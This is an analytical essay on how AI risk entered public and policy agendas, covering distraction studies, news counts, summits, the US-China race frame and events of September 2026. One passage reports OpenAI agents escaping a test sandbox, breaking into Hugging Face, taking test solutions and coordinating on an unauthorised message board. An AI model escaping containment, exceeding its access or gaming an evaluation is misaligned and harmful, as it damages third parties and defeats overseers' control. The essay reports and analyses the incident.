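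The article's title is broader than the experiments support. Hoes was more careful in the university's press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey. Someone who reads about extinction every week for three years may react differently. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas editors have limited space and foundations have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whom people hold responsible for AI's harms, which was the other worry of Gebru and colleagues.

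Even so, this is good evidence that a warning about extinction doesn't make ordinary readers care less about present harms, at least in the short run. The best of the three studies found no drop in that concern.

### Space in the news

Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines themselves, so their experiments can't show what editors do. Counts of published articles are better evidence of that. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that mentioned some negative effect of AI. An article could count towards more than one category.

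| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, mainly economic harm and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in only 7% of articles, even though the period included both open letters of 2023, and it is unlikely to have displaced much other coverage. But the count doesn't account for audience size, and one alarming interview on the evening news may reach more people than a hundred short articles about privacy.

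Environmental damage, such as that from the energy and water data centres use, is the present harm most likely to have lost attention, if any did. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risk less often (0.7% against 2.4%). The political divide over climate change is a simpler explanation for this pattern than a trade-off in attention between the two risks. The highest share for existential risk was 23.1%, among right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but this figure is probably based on only a handful of articles.

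The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues, which sorts risks differently, found that coverage of specific present harms varied widely by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Coverage of malicious use was most common in Australia (38.6%) and least common in the United States (31.1%). Coverage of discrimination and toxic content was most common in Israel (25.9%) and least common in India (15.5%).

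In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets often covered different problems within the same category of risk. In stories about AI safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with guardrails that break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind. In stories about discrimination, left-leaning outlets covered mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of color and the arrest of a pregnant woman whom facial recognition had wrongly flagged as a carjacking suspect. Right-leaning outlets covered Google's Gemini, which had drawn the founding fathers as people of color, and chatbots they believed were biased against conservatives.

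These are examples rather than counts, but they complicate the hypothesis that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Right-leaning outlets, the ones that wrote about annihilation, also covered discrimination more often than left-leaning outlets did (36.1% of articles compared with 24.9%). Talk of extinction had not stopped them from covering discrimination, although much of that coverage was probably not about the harms Gebru and colleagues had in mind.

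Both counts leave out articles behind paywalls, which the researchers could not collect, cover only English-language outlets and rely on a language model to sort the risks. When the researchers checked 1,060 of the model's decisions for the 27-country study, about 15% were plainly wrong. More importantly, neither study shows change over time, which is needed to test whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The Swedish count of AI news from 2023 comes closer to a test. It found faster growth in articles about short-term risks, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, though coverage of those risks might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

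### Money and legislators' time

Much of the evidence on money and legislation comes from *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about extinction. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on current harms. The post covers policy, funding, Google searches and Twitter followers, and includes a complaint that people on both sides had asserted their view without looking for evidence. Grunewald also examined whether climate change has distracted environmentalists from problems such as air pollution, but found the evidence inconclusive.

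Grunewald used search data to estimate how interest in existential risk from AI affected interest in 14 other topics, controlling for interest in AI generally. The topics were present harms and the researchers and organisations that work on them. For ten topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and to reduce searches for "copyright" and, very slightly, for "AI ethics". Grunewald names only copyright as a possible exception to the general finding and notes that the topic extends far beyond AI. "AI ethics" is closer to what the critics care about, so that small negative result deserved a mention too.

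Grunewald admits that the statistical model is not accurate, because other events could have changed several kinds of searches at once. Prominent critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker did gain followers faster around the spring of 2023, but critics can gain followers from a public argument about extinction without helping anyone AI has harmed.

Grunewald lists grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms. The listed grants total about $3.1 million for 2021 and $3.3 million for 2023. One of the three, the Algorithmic Justice League, received $1.33 million over three years from Ford in August 2023, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021, but the total for the other two fell. In November 2023, ten philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without giving a timeline. These figures don't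 suggest that funding collapsed, but foundations often take many months to award a grant, so Grunewald's December 2023 post could reflect only the earliest effects of talk about extinction.

On the other side, Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a policy specialist with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people who worry about extinction have money and access to policymakers. But Loi and colleagues don't identify a grant or hearing that would otherwise have gone to a present harm, which they would need to do to show distraction. Much of Open Philanthropy's money might never have gone to work on discrimination or labour conditions anyway.

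The legislative record up to 2024 offers little support for the hypothesis that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights in the same year. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The best counterexample is the British AI summit of November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk. Its organisers replied that other international and national bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

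Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they concede that some trade-offs may exist. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. Their paper is not independent confirmation, because it relies heavily on Grunewald's post and one of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute. A list of laws that mention present harms can't show how many more such laws there would have been if legislators had never heard of superintelligence. President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, the main American example of a policy covering both kinds of risk.

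*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, sensibly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but don't settle whether it diverts funding and regulatory attention. Testing the effect on funding and regulation would require comparing the same foundations' budgets, or the same committees' hearings, over several years before and after 2023. It would also require a comparison group, such as countries where extinction received little attention, to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

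Legislators can sometimes address present harms and the risk of extinction together. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. There is also some agreement on the burden of proof. Like the pause letter's drafters, Gebru and colleagues wanted the "onus of creating tools that are safe" to fall on the companies that build and deploy them.

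Where people do have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction, proof that talk of extinction is a distraction would not settle the argument. The philosopher Price answered Nature with a rule from risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that rule, moving some money from present harms to preventing extinction could be right. Loi and colleagues would reply that the probabilities are only experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented, and that multiplying them by enormous numbers of future people gives a false impression of precision. Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was drawing attention away from this disagreement about how large the risks are.

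## How governments named the issue: safety, opportunity, security and the race with China

Governments also have to choose which AI problem to put first, and the names of their summits and institutes partly reflect that choice. Between 2023 and 2026, the name of a series of international summits changed from "AI Safety" to "AI Action" to "AI Impact". Britain and the United States each dropped "safety" from the name of their institute for testing AI models. The summits' declarations and the institutes' work only partly support the idea that these changes mean governments lost interest in AI's dangers.

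### Three summits

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and lists problems of control alongside deliberate misuse. It uses the word "safety" a dozen times and "risk" more often.

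Yet the declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", and its signatories recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They promised research, better safety testing and another meeting, but did not commit to delaying or forbidding anything. Governments were therefore already enthusiastic about AI and reluctant to bind anyone when they still called the issue "safety".

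After a summit in Seoul in 2024, France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In *Remarks*, the US vice president, JD Vance (2025), told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier summit. He said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a very promising technology. Near the end he added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window, but focus matters". This was unusually open agenda-setting in the strict sense, because Vance urged governments to turn their attention to opportunity without arguing that the risks were small.

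He also described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools for liberty in the right ones. The comparison implies that the danger of AI depends on who holds it. But a sabre does not act by itself, so the comparison does not cover a system that its own developers cannot control, which was one of the Bletchley signatories' worries.

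The Paris statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, 58 countries signed it, along with the European Union and the African Union, while the United States and Britain refused. The two governments seem to have refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vance wanted less regulation and less talk of risk, whereas the British government complained that the text did too little on national security and lacked practical clarity about global governance.

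India's AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration.

| Summit | Initial support for the statement | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | No | Yes |
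| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". At Bletchley, governments had affirmed that deepening their understanding of "potential risks" was "especially urgent", while in New Delhi they noted that doing so for "the potential security aspects" remained "important". Most of the New Delhi text is about access to computing power, skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. Most of the endorsing countries have no company that could build a frontier model, and getting any benefit from AI is a more pressing problem for them, so complacency is not the only reasonable explanation for this focus.

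The agenda changed, but governments took on hardly any new obligations, and they had few to begin with. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found only voluntary initiatives in the New Delhi text, with no concrete commitments. The lack of commitments probably helps explain the American endorsement, which the think tank Brookings considered noteworthy after the US refusal in Paris. At the same summit, President Trump's science adviser declared that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, a position compatible with endorsing a list of voluntary projects.

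In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the adviser, Michael Kratsios (2026), welcomed the summits' change of name from "safety" to "action" to "impact". But he doubted that the change was much more than "cosmetic", since many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thought fear had wasted for decades. Though hostile to the word "safety", he supported some of the work done under that name. He said that rules to safeguard the public interest were necessary if people were to trust AI, and he announced an initiative on standards for AI agents.

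### Two institutes change their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after Vance's speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". The same press release announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Both statements can be true only if bias had never been a focus. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, similarly claimed that it had concentrated on security from the start.

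The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that outside experts worried the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Kyle (2025) defended the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, saying that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. He said the institute would study the most serious risks, including the possibility of danger "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them.

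The new British name therefore didn't exclude loss of control, the risk that most concerns people who talk about extinction. It also brought attention to some present harms, such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Discrimination lost the most attention, at least at this institute. The government had separated harms that police and intelligence agencies deal with from harms that they mostly don't, rather than present harms from future ones.

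In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that he wanted the center to study "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

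That second task changed the agency's role by making an evaluator of American models also an advocate for the companies that make them. The word "demonstrable" puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks a risk deserves study, but evaluators often have to study a risk before they can demonstrate it. A strict reading would exclude loss of control until something had already gone wrong.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The trade publication FedScoop wrote that the center's main role appeared "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models and act as the industry's contact in government. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Both were partly right. Testing continued, and in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for it, which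 covered the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the public had little chance to judge the framework, because the White House still had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

By November 2026 the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). These changes probably affect its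 usefulness more than either new name did, since an institute with "safety" in its title could also answer to politicians and keep its findings secret.

### What the race frame assumes

Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety", The Washington Times (2025) reported. Kratsios described the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a strategy for "winning the AI race". In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

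The race frame replaces the question of whether an AI system is safe enough to build with the question of who will build it first. A six-month delay then counts as six months given to a rival, rather than as a postponement of some benefits that gives researchers time to test. The burden of proof also shifts from the developer who wants to go ahead to the person who wants to wait, who must now show that waiting won't lose the lead.

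The race frame has all four elements of a frame in Entman's definition: a problem (falling behind China), a cause (regulation and the people who campaign for it), a moral judgement (democracies deserve to win) and a remedy (build faster). The one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023 had neither a cause nor a remedy. This difference may give the race frame an advantage with politicians, who like proposals they can act on.

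The argument underneath it goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever first builds far more capable AI will gain a large, perhaps permanent, military and economic advantage.
2. China will try to build it whatever the United States does.
3. The world would be worse off if China had that advantage.
4. The United States should therefore not slow down unless China does.

Someone who fears AI can accept all of this. Amodei, who wants development to slow, also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. If the second step is right, an American halt would only change who makes the decisions about dangerous AI, not prevent it.

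The case for racing depends on AI being powerful enough to decide the future and obedient enough to decide it in its owner's favour. Both could be true, but controlling a superintelligence is an unsolved technical problem, and the race frame makes that easy to forget. If nobody knows how to do it when the first superintelligence is built, the country that builds it will lose control of it, and its rival will not benefit either.

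On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", in one of six posts that day. The post is quoted in The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia, and called opponents of the technology traitors. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

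Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observed that Trump had turned a long and complicated debate into his usual story of hoaxes and conspiracies, with himself at the centre. Calling a risk a hoax, rather than calling it small, invites questions about who invented it and why instead of evidence about how models behave, so Trump did not need to show that anyone could control advanced AI. His AI adviser David Sacks had already answered those questions by pointing to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

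### How large is the lead?

Kratsios supported the claim of an American lead by citing the value of American companies, their planned spending of nearly $700 billion in a year, and the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms, over three quarters of them abroad. Those figures show that the American industry is enormous, but judging whether a delay would lose the lead also requires knowing how long China would need to catch up.

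Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap is still months for models the public can use, though American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

A seven-month lead leaves time for some extra testing before each release, but not for the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain, unless China also slows down or the United States widens the gap. Trump's worry is fair on this point. However, a slowdown may shrink the lead by less than its own length, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models. Kratsios himself said that when rivals announce breakthroughs, American companies recognise "the tell-tale signs of American innovation". If he is right, slowing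 American development would also slow Chinese development somewhat, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Does talk of a race feed the race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. The description alone could make each side feel less secure, discourage cooperation and make it seem reasonable to cut corners on safety, even if neither government had been racing before. They suggested that researchers and politicians talk instead about shared problems and benefits.

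In a well-known Cold War case, American politicians warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, expanded the American missile force anyway.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show how the mechanism could work with AI. Teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one. Here *e* is "enmity", or how bad a rival's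 victory seems, and at *e* = 1 it seems as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level more than *Δ* lower, which gives it a payoff of almost *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore gains nothing by cutting corners when *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at that level, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead, safety rises to 0.4 if *e* falls to 0.5, and the leader can be perfectly safe if *e* falls to 0.2.

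The numbers are only illustrative, and real companies can do some safety work without losing speed. But the formula supports part of each side's argument about China. A bigger lead allows more caution, which supports those who want to protect the American lead. That lead helps only if the leader uses it to be more cautious, and Trump argued, as Basu reports it, that any slowdown would squander it. Rhetoric about a catastrophic Chinese victory raises *e*, which makes both countries readier to take risks with the same technology.

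In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence and that American talk of one could help to create it. It is hard to tell whether this has happened. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking skills. His remarks might reflect the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, or they might be a normal reaction to models that are good at hacking. American limits on chip exports to China give Beijing another reason to compete, whatever American politicians say.

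China described the companies' call for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. These statements object to how the proposal was presented, in an essay that also described China's possible success as a grave danger, and do not defend rapid AI development. A proposal that needs Chinese cooperation is likely to lose some of its appeal in Beijing if it is presented as a way of staying ahead of China. The companies may have had little choice, since Washington would hardly listen to a proposal that ignored the competition.

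### Guardrails and human control in late 2026

Most skeptics of an agreement doubt that either side would trust the other to keep it. The security consultant John Strand told TechRadar that "someone slowing down only works if they believe the other guy" will too. He also noted that the nuclear powers began to discuss limits once the consequences looked serious enough. They did so while they were still rivals, so competition alone doesn't rule out an agreement.

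International leaders gave AI unusual attention at the United Nations in late September. Aguirre's *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute (2026) listed a declaration by 22 countries that AI must stay under human control and a call for "responsible pacing" by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, but in the same month the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

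"Super intelligence" soon became an official American term. On 4 October, less than three weeks after his posts about a hoax, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Until then, the people using the term had mainly been those promising such AI or warning about it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement had said that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. The new name of the American testing center presents superintelligence as something to advance through innovation and standards, which presupposes that it is coming and that the government's job is to help it along properly.

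Trump's language about risk softened that autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). These remarks were far milder than calling the whole subject a hoax, but the condition about China remained. A proposed rule still had to avoid setting the country back in the race before anyone considered whether it would make AI safer.

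Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but this appeared in no written statement, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). A spoken agreement described by only one side is weak evidence of a deal, but it does count against the claim that China will not discuss limits.

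Britain took up the same phrase on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office promised that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. This returned loss of control to the top of a British government's agenda for the first time since Bletchley.

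"Human control" has wide appeal because almost nobody is against it. A government can endorse it and still race to develop AI if it believes its own engineers can keep control, while another can endorse it as a reason to stop. It also leaves open which humans should have control, which Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on. Independent checks and the disclosure of incidents are the parts of Burnham's plan that would test a government's sincerity, because others could see if a company or country failed to provide them. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the plan will not place a new legal duty on companies in Britain until other governments have given their views.

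## September 2026: how slowing AI down became a leading news story

In March 2026, AI risk seemed to have almost disappeared from public debate. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalled the warnings of 2023 and concluded that people had since moved on to using AI for work, school and planning birthday parties. On 12 September, the leaders of four rival AI companies agreed, within nine hours, that development should go more slowly. When Trump responded on 14 September by calling AI risk a hoax, the story had been prominent in the news for less than a week.

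### From a hacking incident to four endorsements

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". The next day, Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026) described a single agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had traded messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

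On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their stated reason was that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention Hugging Face.

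Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day and noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter. On the first evening, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn employee numbers. At least a quarter of the eventual 1,376 signed anonymously, according to Deseret News (2026). Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 statement on superintelligence as too vague and had since joined OpenAI, signed under his own name. He said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it.

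On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His reply probably mattered a good deal, because a company can dismiss a former employee more easily than the person who runs its alignment research.

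Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Two days later *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the mood in Washington, and a letter urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess so members could deal with AI (Solender, 2026, *Scoop: Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*).

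On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that it appeared at 10 a.m. US Eastern time and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Berkowitz presents Musk's support as a shock because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the pause letter in 2023.

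The four leaders differed in what they promised. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the sort of access employees have. Musk's three-word statement contained no commitment. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but also wanted companies to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

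### The attack as a focusing event

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, with the harm falling on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at about the same time, so officials and companies have little time to prepare a reassuring account, while groups that already wanted change can point to the event as proof. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law it had argued over for more than a decade.

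The attack on Hugging Face meets most of these conditions. It surprised the public, OpenAI considered it unprecedented, and Congress learned of it from the same announcement as everyone else. It meets the condition of harm least well, because nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and the community affected consisted mainly of software developers. Television viewers could see what the oil had done to Alaska's seabirds, but to find the Hugging Face attack alarming, people had to accept an argument about what more capable agents might do next. Amodei was still making that argument seven weeks later.

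Birkland also expected the organisations responsible for a disaster to play it down. OpenAI did so less than one might expect. By late August it was calling the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*). METR's review came out at the same time as OpenAI's own, so a more reassuring account would have been hard to sustain.

People agreed that the attack was serious but drew different lessons from it. In July OpenAI concluded mainly that security and safety had to keep up with capabilities, and it invited defenders to apply for access to its models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the incident proved that safety work should happen in the open, with "broad access to AI for every defender". Amodei cited the attack as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own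 development. In Entman's terms, they agreed on the problem but not on the remedy. The second theory is useful here because an event can make a problem urgent without strengthening the case for any of the proposed solutions.

### What was missing in 2023

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He wanted to know why officials can ignore an idea for years and then suddenly take it seriously. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less separately. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a crisis. Specialists work on proposals, which they may do long before anyone needs them. Politics includes elections, the public mood and the strength of organised interests. Major change becomes likely when somebody joins all three during what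 Kingdon called a policy window, which usually closes quickly.

In 2023 the public had ChatGPT and a series of expert warnings, but no AI system had done anything much like what the experts feared. Amodei now says that slowing down "made little sense" then because there was so little to learn from the models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument conveniently excuses his own company's pace in those years, but the models of early 2023 could not have carried out the Hugging Face attack.

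The pause letter made a proposal, but it included no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4" or to check that companies had stopped. The one-sentence statement on extinction contained no proposal, and neither did Coxon's posts. On 10 September, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had failed to say what people were supposed to do about the threat. Two days later, Amodei offered a three-step plan that started with placing outside evaluators inside the companies. He is a good example of Kingdon's "policy entrepreneur", someone who has a proposal ready and attaches it to whatever problem has caught people's attention.

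The large AI companies rejected a pause in 2023. Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that even in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on regardless. By September the midterm elections were 51 days away and the public had turned against data centres. Fortune (2026) dates that turn to February and March, and cites a later poll in which 64% of respondents thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. But 77% were worried about electricity prices, so the poll shows that the public was ready to hear bad news about AI companies, but is little evidence that people feared extinction.

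All three elements were weak in 2023 when it came to slowing AI down. The event was probably the most important, since Amodei cites it as a reason for changing his mind and the other company heads endorsed what he wrote. The year did offer an opening for milder measures, as Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit show.

The opening in September 2026 was also only partial. On 13 September, Speaker Johnson said Congress should resist "imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). A day later, CBS News published *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By 17 September, 107 House Democrats had asked for votes on AI safeguards (Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*), but the Republican majority controlled the schedule. Kingdon distinguishes the subjects officials are paying attention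 to from those they are about to decide on. Slowing AI down had officials' attention, but because Trump and Johnson both opposed it, it had little chance of coming up for a decision that month.

Kingdon's theory is too easy to apply in hindsight. If Congress had passed a law in September, the same facts about elections and data centres would have looked like evidence that the policy window was wide open.

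### Who put it on the agenda?

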